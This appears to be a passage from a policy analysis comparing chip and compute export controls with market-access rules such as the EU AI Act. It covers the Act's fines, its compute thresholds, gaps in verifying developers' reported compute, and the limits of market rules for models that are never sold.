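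Supporters can reasonably argue that the chip supply chain is so hard to copy that using it now is worth losing some power later. That choice is less attractive for a treaty than for a short-term advantage over a rival, because a treaty might need control over chip production for decades, and the checks built into chips would take most of a decade to develop and spread.

A government can reduce the incentive to build alternatives by restricting less. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of AI compute and ordinary computing, and using controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. A buyer in Brazil with a few hundred chips would then have little reason to pay more for a worse supplier. The trade-off is that as algorithms improve, small users could eventually train models that match today's leading ones.

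### Rules for access to a market

Some AI rules do not depend on where compute is. The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the European market, even if an American company trained them in Texas and runs them in Virginia. Developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them and address copyright. Those whose models pose a systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Prabhakar and colleagues report that these duties began to apply in August 2025.

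The EU can enforce these duties because companies want European customers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If American companies moved a fifth of the world's compute to Malaysia, they would still have the same duties and face the same fines when they sold their models in Germany.

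Market rules suit more governments than compute rules do, because customers are spread across countries much more evenly than AI chips. A country's weight as a market depends largely on its population and how much people there can spend, so it resembles the country's share of installed bandwidth more than its share of compute. But a small country acting alone has little leverage, since a developer could stop selling there.

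Enforcement still relies partly on knowing how much compute a developer used, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. The EU's threshold has become low for a leading model, since Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute. One proposal would raise it to 10²⁶ operations, but that would exempt some models that are just as capable with less compute because of better algorithms.

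A market rule does little about a model that its developer never offers for sale. A company could train a dangerous model in another country and use it only for its own research, or a government could keep one for its military. The EU could bar that company's other products from Europe only if it knew about the model and had a legal basis to act. Rules on chips or data centers are more useful in these cases because they can apply before anyone has a product to sell.
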